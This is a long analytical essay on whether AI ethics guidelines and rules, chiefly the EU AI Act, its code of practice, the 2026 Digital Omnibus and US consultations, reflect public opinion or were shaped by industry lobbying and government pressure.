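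Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies don't match what citizens want. The most popular package combined safety, government authority and international rules, which they match with the EU AI Act and the OECD principles. The least popular combined innovation, self-regulation and national rules, which they say approximates current American policy. Their conclusion is convincing for the United States, at least on safety, because Americans preferred safety to speed by 17 points.

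The charge is weaker for China, since national rules written by the state are roughly what Chinese respondents chose, though people living under an autocracy may be careful about what they tell a survey company. Placing the OECD principles in the most popular package is generous, since they are meant to foster innovation as well as trust. The experiment measured views on who should write the rules, but did not directly measure views on whether the rules should be binding, which is the main difference between the OECD's text and the EU's. Even the AI Act leaves out military systems, although people wanted international rules on war more than on any other subject.

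Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. People who draft guidelines usually belong to this group, so guidelines could depart from the public's priorities even without lobbying. But the elite's preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger, so these drafters might also favor tighter control of companies than the public would.

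Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, and geography may explain part of the difference. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A large share of the elite group may therefore come from the two countries where safety mattered least.

### People who build AI and people who talk about it

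Earlier work suggested that the people who make AI have different priorities from the people it affects. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people representative of the American public, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed respondents who failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 remained.

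Respondents first picked the five most important values from a list of 12. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers made similar choices, but fewer picked accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also rated most values as less important when they considered particular systems.

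Respondents then said what developers should do when two values conflict. All three groups put safety ahead of transparency and human autonomy, and most people put privacy ahead of performance. The groups disagreed most about fairness versus performance, with the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaning towards fairness. Among practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, twice the share in the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness.

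Judging by these results, the practitioners alone would have written a list that said more about fairness and inclusion than the public asked for, and less about how well the product works. That doesn't fit the simple story that industry insiders write guidelines to suit their employers. However, the practitioners were not a random sample. Most had answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey on responsible AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do.

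The values practitioners pick from a list may also be a poor guide to what they do at work. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents and gave them dilemmas built around the same 12 values. Most rarely reasoned from the values, and talked instead about the law, company policy and what customers wanted. One software engineer held that responsibility lies with whoever uses a tool, never with the tool. Eleven interviews can't establish how common this is. But if many engineers think this way, even a guideline that ranked values as the public does might not change much.

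*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 members of the American public with those of the 100 people Time magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. The study turned 40 of the hopes and fears in Time's interviews with the influencers into short statements. Members of the public then chose between pairs of statements, which produced a ranking. They put upholding human rights first, scientific breakthroughs second and keeping AI under human oversight third. The fear that strict regulation would slow AI down came last.

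Influencers under 38 were closest to the public, followed by academics. Influencers over 38 were the furthest away, and billionaires and people who worked in Silicon Valley were also far from it. Billionaires talked about productivity, creativity and leisure, while many members of the public worried about losing their jobs.

The comparison is rough. The public answered a researcher's questions, whereas the influencers had spoken to journalists about their own work. Time's list also includes artists, academics and political advisers, so the influencers do not all represent industry. The public could rank only concerns that some influencer had raised, and did so after reading the views of at least five of them, which gave the influencers some control over the agenda. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that influencers emphasise regulation to distract attention from making money. The interviews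 could not show this, and it fits poorly with the public's own ranking, which put avoiding strict regulation last.

### What organisations asked the EU for

Organisations answer government consultations in the hope of changing the rules, so their answers bear more directly on capture. The European Commission held such a consultation in early 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed replies from 505 organisations in the EU, of which 201 were companies or business associations. The organisations rated the importance of six concerns, such as discrimination and threats to safety, from 1 to 5. They also rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

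| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, but the gap was smaller than many arguments about capture suggest. A score of 4 meant "important", so the average company told the Commission that binding requirements mattered. The gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where companies had more to gain from a permissive law and campaigners had probably seen more of the harm from AI.

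The scores probably understate the distance between the groups. Companies could easily endorse human oversight in 2020, when nobody had decided what it would require of them. By June 2023 the European Parliament had agreed on detailed duties, and about 150 executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. Companies may also support regulation less in private, as Wei and colleagues reported. The organisations also chose to take part, so we can infer little from the sample about firms that did not.

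Tallberg and colleagues quote two comments that show the difference more clearly than the averages do. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities, and wanted examples of AI's benefits. PICUM, which campaigns for undocumented migrants, worried about the use of AI in policing and immigration control. A drafter could include both comments in a preamble without deciding whether a border force may use a particular system.

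### How much weight the answers can bear

Anyone using survey results to measure the public interest has to consider how the researchers worded the question. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, one purpose was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" and the other "technological innovation in AI". Only the first mentions people. To compensate, the researchers introduced each topic with a balanced account of risks and benefits, but respondents did not have to give up anything in particular. Someone who prefers safety in general might feel differently about a rule that delayed a cancer test by a year.

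Jakesch and colleagues found shifts of this kind when they described specific systems to respondents. Respondents tended to put performance ahead of fairness for a system that detects disease, and fairness ahead of performance for one that screens loan applications. Both choices are sensible, so a guideline with a fixed ranking of the two values would get one of the cases wrong. Drafters therefore have a reason to leave the order open even without pressure from industry.

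Some of the preferences also look unstable. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people the three subjects in random order and found that the preference for government over firms was 4 points stronger on the second subject, and 3 points stronger on the third, than on the first. Since the preference averaged only 3 points overall, people must have had almost none at the start. They may have worked out what they thought as they answered, or fallen into a habit. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order, so that finding is much more reliable.

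People also chose the proposal shown first 56% of the time, an effect almost as large as that of safety. Because the order was random, this does not distort the results, but it suggests that people made many choices without much thought. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so inattention probably weakened the measured preferences rather than producing them.

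A conjoint experiment can also mislead about what most people want, because how often people choose a feature depends on both how many of them want it and how much they care about it. Suppose people choose between two proposals, one for safety and one for innovation. Of 100 people, 40 always choose safety. The other 60 prefer innovation but care more about who writes the rules, so they choose by purpose only when both proposals have the same author. If the authors differ in half the pairs, and the author these 60 people prefer wrote the safety proposal in half of those, they will choose safety a quarter of the time. Safety then wins 55% of the choices, even though most people prefer innovation.

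Anything so extreme is unlikely in Lundgren and Tallberg's results for Britain or Germany, where the preference for safety was very large, but it is a real possibility in Brazil or India. Counting how strongly people feel may be reasonable, since a rule that protects people who care deeply may be better than one that mildly pleases a few more. But a politician who cited the 61% as "61% of people want safety first" would be misreporting it. And as the voting cycle described earlier shows, even when a true majority supports each part of a package, there may be no stable majority for the whole.

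Opinions will also change with events. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, and Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where accidents have changed what the public wants from regulators. Most of the well-known guidelines date from 2019 or earlier, so a mismatch with a survey from December 2025 could mean that the drafters ignored the public, or only that public opinion has changed since.

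### What the guidelines contain and who wrote them

*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that most early reviews of AI guidelines looked for common ground and said less about how guideline authors differed. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 major guidelines and was as interested in what they left out as in what they shared. An earlier version of the paper tabulated the issues in 21 guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness appeared in 17 of them, and transparency and safety in 15.

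Hagendorff noticed that the guidelines most often covered issues for which engineers had found technical fixes or could hope to find them. A company can buy or build a tool that measures bias in a model, but no such tool improves the pay of the people who label its data, and only one guideline discussed hidden costs of this kind. Two discussed protection for whistleblowers. None discussed industry funding of university research, in which many of the guidelines' authors had a personal stake.

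Hagendorff also counted the issues by type of author. Guidelines from industry covered 9.1 on average and those from science 10.5. The gap would be wider if he had not classed two long IEEE documents, which covered 14 and 18 issues, as industry texts. Without them the industry average falls to 6.8. The lists from Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and IBM covered six each.

Company lists cover fewer issues partly because most of them are short. Microsoft's had 75 words. But length doesn't fully explain the difference. IBM used almost 4,500 words to cover six issues, while the Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference of researchers, covered 12 in fewer than 650.

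*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), a larger review with similar findings, checked 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 topics. Documents from governments and NGOs covered more topics than those from companies and engaged more with law and regulation. It is fairly clear, then, that guidelines differ depending on who writes them.

The reason is less clear. A company that hopes to avoid legislation would leave law out of its principles, but so would one writing instructions for its own engineers, who have no power to legislate. A government has to think about employment and schools because it is responsible for them. Checking whether companies also leave out issues they clearly control, such as the treatment of whistleblowers, would help separate the innocent explanation from the self-interested one. None of the four company lists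 in Hagendorff's table mentions the treatment of whistleblowers, but neither do most of the guidelines from governments and scientists.

Another explanation, from Hagendorff, is that men wrote most of the guidelines. Women made up 37% of the authors he could identify. He argues that men tend to treat ethics as a matter of rules and calculation, and that the three reports from the AI Now Institute, which women led, paid more attention to AI's wider social and environmental effects. But AI Now is also critical of the industry, which would explain the difference at least as well.

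### Whether a majority view is the public interest

Researchers have since reviewed collections of as many as 200 documents, but counting topics can't directly show whether guidelines depart from what people want. This is because surveys like these force respondents to rank values, which guidelines generally avoid doing, as Jobin and colleagues found. A document that lists safety, privacy, fairness and innovation side by side is compatible with almost any set of preferences.

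Omissions from guidelines are easier to compare with public opinion, because Moreira and colleagues asked the public about some of the omitted issues. The drafters do seem to have missed one public concern, the danger that AI might threaten humanity's existence. By Hagendorff's reading, none of the 21 guidelines discussed it, although the Asilomar principles mention it briefly. The public ranked preventing AI from destroying humanity sixth out of 40. Hagendorff thought the omission natural, since in his view the real experts regarded strong AI as a rather absurd idea. That judgement looks much weaker now, and the case shows how drafters can leave out a public concern simply because they don't share it, without any company intervening.

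The guidelines and the public both neglected some other issues. Hagendorff criticised the guidelines for ignoring low-paid data workers, but the American public ranked protecting such workers in poorer countries 32nd. Inclusive and democratic development of AI came 33rd, and removing bias from hiring systems 30th. If the American majority's priorities define the public interest, a guideline that ignores data workers does not depart from it.

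Few people would accept that conclusion. The survey also left out the data workers, because it covered only people living in the United States. Even if a survey included everyone, the majority might be willing to impose a serious harm on a minority. For example, a police force might propose a face-recognition system that helps catch more criminals but often misidentifies people from one small ethnic group. Most of the population would benefit from the system and never suffer a mistaken arrest. A guideline that forbade it might be right even if it were unpopular.

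Survey results are good evidence for the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss's test requires, but they can't replace it. Jakesch and colleagues say that consensus alone may not justify a rule, and suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to give their reasons whenever they go against a widely held preference. A drafter who protected data workers although most people were indifferent could easily give such reasons. One who put faster innovation ahead of safety in Britain, where the public favoured safety by 22 points, would have to name a benefit large enough to justify the risk and say who would receive it.

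## Whether company pressure has changed the text of rules

Surveys can show that a rule departs from what people want, but not who is responsible. Finding that out requires comparing successive drafts with what companies asked for in between. The EU offers the best evidence, because it has been writing or rewriting AI rules almost continuously since 2018, and campaigners and journalists have obtained many of the lobbying papers. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires that the drafts moved away from the public interest and that the companies' own efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift.

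Technology companies spend heavily on EU lobbying, but their spending doesn't show whether they changed the text of AI rules. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, puts the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates corporations, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025. This money went towards lobbying on every kind of digital law, and a company may spend more because it is losing.

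### The expert group and its "red lines"

In 2018 the European Commission set up the expert group that wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. By SOMO's count, 37 of its 56 experts represented the technology industry, and nine of the experts from universities and civil society had funding ties to the largest companies.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described its work in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives, along with members who wanted a more positive document,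 then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

This is better evidence than most charges of capture have, because it includes an earlier text, a later one, and people who demanded the change. But it is the account of one member, Metzinger, who was angry about the result. Industry was also not united, since the colleague who helped him draft the red lines worked for the online retailer Zalando. Metzinger also says that some of the pressure came from members who simply wanted to say something hopeful about AI.

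The change probably mattered less than it seemed at the time. Red lines in a guideline would not have stopped anybody, and the AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring, with heavy fines. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, but governments had their own reasons to exclude military systems. It is fairly clear that companies helped soften the guideline, but no lasting effect on the law has been established.

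SOMO goes further and argues that industry's dominance of the group led the Commission to regulate AI like a product and leave private standards bodies to interpret key parts of the law. A simpler explanation is that the Commission followed its usual practice. As it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the EU has written product law this way since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements, and standards bodies fill in the technical details. After more than thirty years of this, officials had little need for a company like Google to suggest it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told SOMO that nobody had used standards for fundamental rights before. If so, the Commission may have made the mistake of applying its usual method to a subject it did not suit, without having been captured by industry.

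### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not cover models that can do many kinds of tasks. Legislators then considered several ways to cover them, including an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for authentic human work.

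OpenAI objected to this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which *Time* obtained and published the following June. The company argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and gave developers of such models a separate, shorter list of duties.

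The final negotiations came after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet senior politicians, and France, Germany and Italy opposed strict binding rules for general-purpose models, preferring codes of conduct. The companies won less than SOMO suggests when it says that this version prevailed in December 2023. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points out that a company that rejects the Act's code of practice must still meet these requirements another way.

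The final text of the Act is stricter than the 2021 proposal, which had no duties for these models, but more lenient than the amendment that OpenAI opposed. Mentioning only one of these comparisons can make the same law look like a victory for either side.

The amendment was also badly designed. Almost anything a chatbot writes could pass for human work, so a program that writes birthday greetings might have faced the same duties as one that decides who gets a job interview. OpenAI had a commercial interest in raising this objection, but the objection was reasonable, so dropping the amendment is poor evidence of a move away from the public interest.

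The three governments' change of position is more suspicious, but France and Germany had their own AI developers to protect, among them Mistral, the start-up that the former minister Cédric O advised. If lobbying did change those governments' positions, a small European company may have done as much of it as the American giants. The governments also failed to remove the binding duties. Lobbying may well have made those duties lighter, but the record of the negotiations is too thin to show by how much.

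### Who had access to the code of practice

The Act's duties on general-purpose models were too brief for companies to follow without more detail, which the code of practice had to supply. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code. About 1,000 participants could comment through meetings and workshops, according to Kroet's Euronews report, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

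Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl published before the code was finished, found that these participants did not have equal access. Companies that develop general-purpose models could attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen of these companies, nearly half, were American. The other organisations could not attend and, despite a promise, did not receive the minutes. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves and could react to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

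A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. This claim is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to some. Shortly before the code was finished, Nemitz and Oueslati reported that a few leading American companies had also received exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz is a former senior Commission official, but the claim appeared in an opinion piece opposing the companies' position.

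The Commission had a reason to meet the developers separately, since only they could say whether their engineers were able to carry out a proposed test. Google also complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. But the need for technical advice does not explain why everyone else did not get the minutes.

### One clause in four versions

Unequal access gives companies a chance to change a text, but is not evidence that they succeeded. The treatment of discrimination is a better test, because Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments about the second draft.

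| Stage | Treatment of large-scale, illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| Second draft | A systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce |
| Request from Google and Microsoft | Move it to the optional risks |
| Third draft | Optional, with a check only if the risk is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory with a very powerful model must assess |

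The two companies made the request in identical words, so they had either coordinated or copied from the same source. The next draft met their request. The four compulsory risks in the final code are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make the initial judgement themselves.

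A reasonable legal argument supports the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination seldom needs advanced capabilities. A simple program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions can reject women as effectively as an advanced model can. The drafters may have concluded, as Google and Microsoft said, that the second draft went further than the Act allowed. But the Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and one very popular model could spread the same bias across thousands of employers.

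This is the strongest case for capture in the history of the EU's AI rules so far. Companies made a specific demand, a matching change soon followed, and the public plausibly lost by it. But there is no evidence from the drafters about why they made the change. If their notes showed that the legal argument had convinced them, the companies would have won by persuasion, but if the drafters gave way to keep companies from refusing to sign, notes showing this would come close to proving capture.

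The copyright provisions changed again after the third draft, partly in the companies' favor and partly against them, so comparing only the second and third drafts would be misleading. The second draft required signatories to check for copyright problems in datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required companies to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and it replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a promise of reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final code dropped the measure on other people's datasets, which favored the companies further, but it also required signatories to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service and put technical safeguards in their models.

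### Threats, letters and complaints

A voluntary code needs signatures, so a large company can bargain by threatening not to sign. In a confidential paper, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". In February 2025 Meta said it would not sign, though by Corporate Europe Observatory's account it said it would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative told the Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

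Nemitz and Oueslati think officials let this threat work by treating signatures as the measure of success. The Commission could have approved the code for general use throughout the EU without any company's signature. Companies could still have complied another way, but would have had to show that it was just as good.

Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta's refusal suggests that the drafters did not give the companies everything they asked for. It could also have been partly political. Nemitz and Oueslati say that American companies used refusal to show support for the Trump administration, which opposed European digital rules.

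The administration also pressured the EU directly in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. A foreign government can be a special interest too, but the third draft was already out by then, since participants sent in their last comments on it at the end of March. The letter could therefore have affected the final version at most, and it cannot explain why the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. Vice-President Vance's attack on European regulation in February might have contributed to that change.

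Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that in May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. They said that two of the firms, Wavestone and Intellera, had commercial interests in the rules. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and had won a Microsoft partner award. People involved in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Anyone who summarises hundreds of comments could play down those a client dislikes. But the campaigners did not identify a summary that did this, and their complaint is about a conflict of interest, which can exist without affecting the text of the rules.

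A separate inquiry by the European Ombudswoman concerns the text more directly. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume, but a Member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, not correct it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

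If the complaint is right, a company could follow the code and still disclose less than the Act requires. That would clearly depart from the public purpose, because the legislature had already written it down, but it would not show who asked for the exemption.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

In November 2025, before the Act's main duties on high-risk systems had taken effect, the Commission proposed to amend it. The proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also covered data protection. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared it with the lobbying papers and found many similarities. Industry associations had asked for more time, among other things. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the technical standards came out.

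The Commission's version was somewhat less generous. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and made the final deadlines the starting dates. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

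| Provision | Act of 2024 | Industry request | Proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From August 2026 | At least 12 months after standards | Six months after standards or guidance, December 2027 at the latest | From December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products | From August 2027 | At least 12 months after standards | 12 months after standards or guidance, August 2028 at the latest | From August 2028 |
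| Public registration of systems that suppliers exempt from the high-risk duties | Required | Abolish it | Abolish it | Simplify it |

The adopted law applies the duties for stand-alone systems from December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are ready in January 2027, the fixed date helps companies, because the Commission's proposal would have started the duties five months earlier, in July. If they are not ready until January 2028, the fixed date helps the public, because DigitalEurope's request would have delayed the duties until at least January 2029.

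The official reason for a delay was that the standards were late, which was true. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for them, set up their AI committee in June 2021. More than four years later, the European Commission was still telling the Ombudsman that the standards were in development. Without them, a company that makes software for ranking job applicants would have to guess how accurate the software must be, and a wrong guess would hurt small companies most.

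Industry may also have influenced the delay. In the complaint behind that inquiry, Corporate Europe Observatory said that a few large companies dominated the standards work. But it did not say that they had deliberately slowed it, and without evidence of that, the late standards count against the claim of capture.

The Act lets a supplier decide that its system falls outside the high-risk rules, for example because a program that sorts job applications performs only a minor preparatory task. The supplier must then enter the system in a public database, where a journalist or rejected applicant can find it and challenge the supplier's decision. DigitalEurope and another industry association, Dot Europe, had asked the Commission to drop this registration requirement, and the Commission proposed to do so. Delays in technical standards do not explain the proposal, because suppliers don't need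 those standards to register a system.

The proposal to abolish registration looks more like capture than the delay does. But according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the final law simplified registration for some exempt systems, so the associations apparently did not get the abolition they wanted.

Politicians also wanted to make Europe more competitive. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised European over-regulation in a report for the Commission and gave the AI Act as an example. Officials who believed him had a reason for the delay that did not depend on lobbying. SOMO objects that Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but only one consumer organisation. That is a fair criticism of his consultation, but it does not show that a broader one would have changed his conclusion.

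Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The same law added bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They don't show whether lobbying produced the delay. Few large companies earn much from such products, so even legislators who were taking orders from industry could have added the bans at little cost to it.

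Critics of strict regulation were disappointed as well. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they leave in place most of the duties she considers excessive. Industry lobbyists were asking for further deregulation within weeks of the proposal. Their dissatisfaction is weak evidence either way, since lobbyists have reason to ask for more even when they have already gained a lot.

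The delay matters because someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original Act. Companies asked for a delay and got one, but late standards and concern about competitiveness could each have led to much the same result. The evidence so far does not prove that companies captured the Omnibus.

Comparing texts can mislead in the data-protection half of the package, because a proposal can point in the same direction as a company's request without having come from it. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse a person's request for their own data if answering took a "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed to let them refuse if the person was abusing the right of access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl present the two together, but one test concerns effort and the other abuse. When drivers sought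 their work records from the ride-hailing company Ola, the company called their requests an abuse, though answering might have taken little effort. The German government had also asked for the change to the right of access. On automated decisions, the campaigners themselves conclude that lobbying by insurers, not technology companies, was decisive.

### Comments to American agencies

American agencies generally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before making a binding rule. The comments are usually public, so researchers can study thousands of them. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it.

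Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 40 federal consultations on AI for signs that companies were overwhelming officials with evidence. They collected 13,698 comments, excluded short, duplicated and unreadable ones, and used a language model to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming officials, their comments should have contained more evidence than other people's.

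In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, produced 55% of all self-citations.

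This is good evidence against one route to capture, but it doesn't rule out others. Trade associations usually represent companies, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so a firm may leave the detailed argument to its association. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions. Citation counts miss technical information provided without a citation. For example, a developer may tell the regulator about an unpublished test of its own model that nobody else can check.

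Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the consultations had not led to a rule. The wider research they review is mixed. Some studies of other subjects found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that agencies had left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups while rejecting them, perhaps to prepare for a lawsuit.

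Companies are also more likely to hear that a consultation is happening. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that all three governments relied heavily on their own websites to ask for comments. In early 2024 an American agency gave the public about five weeks to comment on AI models that anyone can download. A lobbyist whose job includes checking such websites would have had plenty of time to respond, but a nurse or a teacher might never have heard about the consultation.

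### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because the White House asked for comments before it wrote the plan. It received 10,068 submissions, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that built a searchable database of them. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed comments before the plan appeared and found that companies disagreed on many points but broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation. Civil society groups put more weight on accountability and reducing risks.

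*AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, then compared the finished plan with comments from 755 organisations. The White House took up several popular requests, such as AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and business. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, all of which many organisations had asked for. It also added priorities of its own, including a campaign against "woke AI" that few organisations had mentioned.

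On safeguards, the result fits what many companies wanted, but the consultation could not have caused the policy of removing "barriers" to American AI. President Trump signed an order promising to do that in his first week back in office, before the White House asked for comments. Companies may have had influence earlier, for instance through the election campaign.

IAPP's method could also miss the kind of influence that matters most, because IAPP looked for themes that many organisations shared. The plan tells federal agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. IAPP classed this pressure on state laws as one of the administration's own ideas, although OpenAI and Google had both objected to state laws in their comments. If two very large companies persuaded the White House, their influence would barely show in a count of 755 comments.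 A researcher would have to compare individual submissions with internal drafts of the plan to find it.

In these comments, companies and the public disagree most clearly about copyright. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented worried about developers training AI on copyrighted work. Many sent near-identical letters accusing OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions to copyright law. The plan does not mention copyright, so neither side got the text it wanted. In his speech launching the plan, however, President Trump said that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

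## Whether governments have rewritten ethics guidance for political or military ends

A government can order a change to an ethics guideline, while a company usually has to persuade somebody to make it. Governments often order these changes in public and give their reasons, so it is easier to find out who acted than it was in Brussels. It is harder to judge whether the new text serves the public, a governing party or the armed forces.

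### An instruction to delete words

In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement and standards agency, published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. According to the document, NIST prepared it through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

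The plan's stated reason was free speech. It argued that because AI will affect how people learn, work and follow the news, government policy should not interfere with expression, and the AI that government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". On this reading, the administration was removing an ideology from the guidance. A risk guide for banks, hospitals and factories should not ask them to adopt one side's position on contested political questions, and officials who label a claim "misinformation" may be wrong.

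Critics of the instruction argue that, by choosing which risks an expert agency may name, the White House put its own politics into a guide the agency had developed in consultation with the public. A hospital chatbot that invents a drug dose is spreading false information whatever anyone thinks of free speech, and a guide that may not mention this problem is less useful to the hospital.

Much depends on whether NIST removes only certain terms or the safeguards as well. The 2023 framework asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, and to have a diverse team, including people from different disciplines, inform their decisions. NIST could drop the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and still advise a hospital to consult nurses as well as programmers. The framework also asks organisations to assess the environmental impact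 of training a model, which they could do without any reference to climate change. If NIST also removed the advice to consult people from different disciplines and assess environmental impact, it would go well beyond the stated concern about speech.

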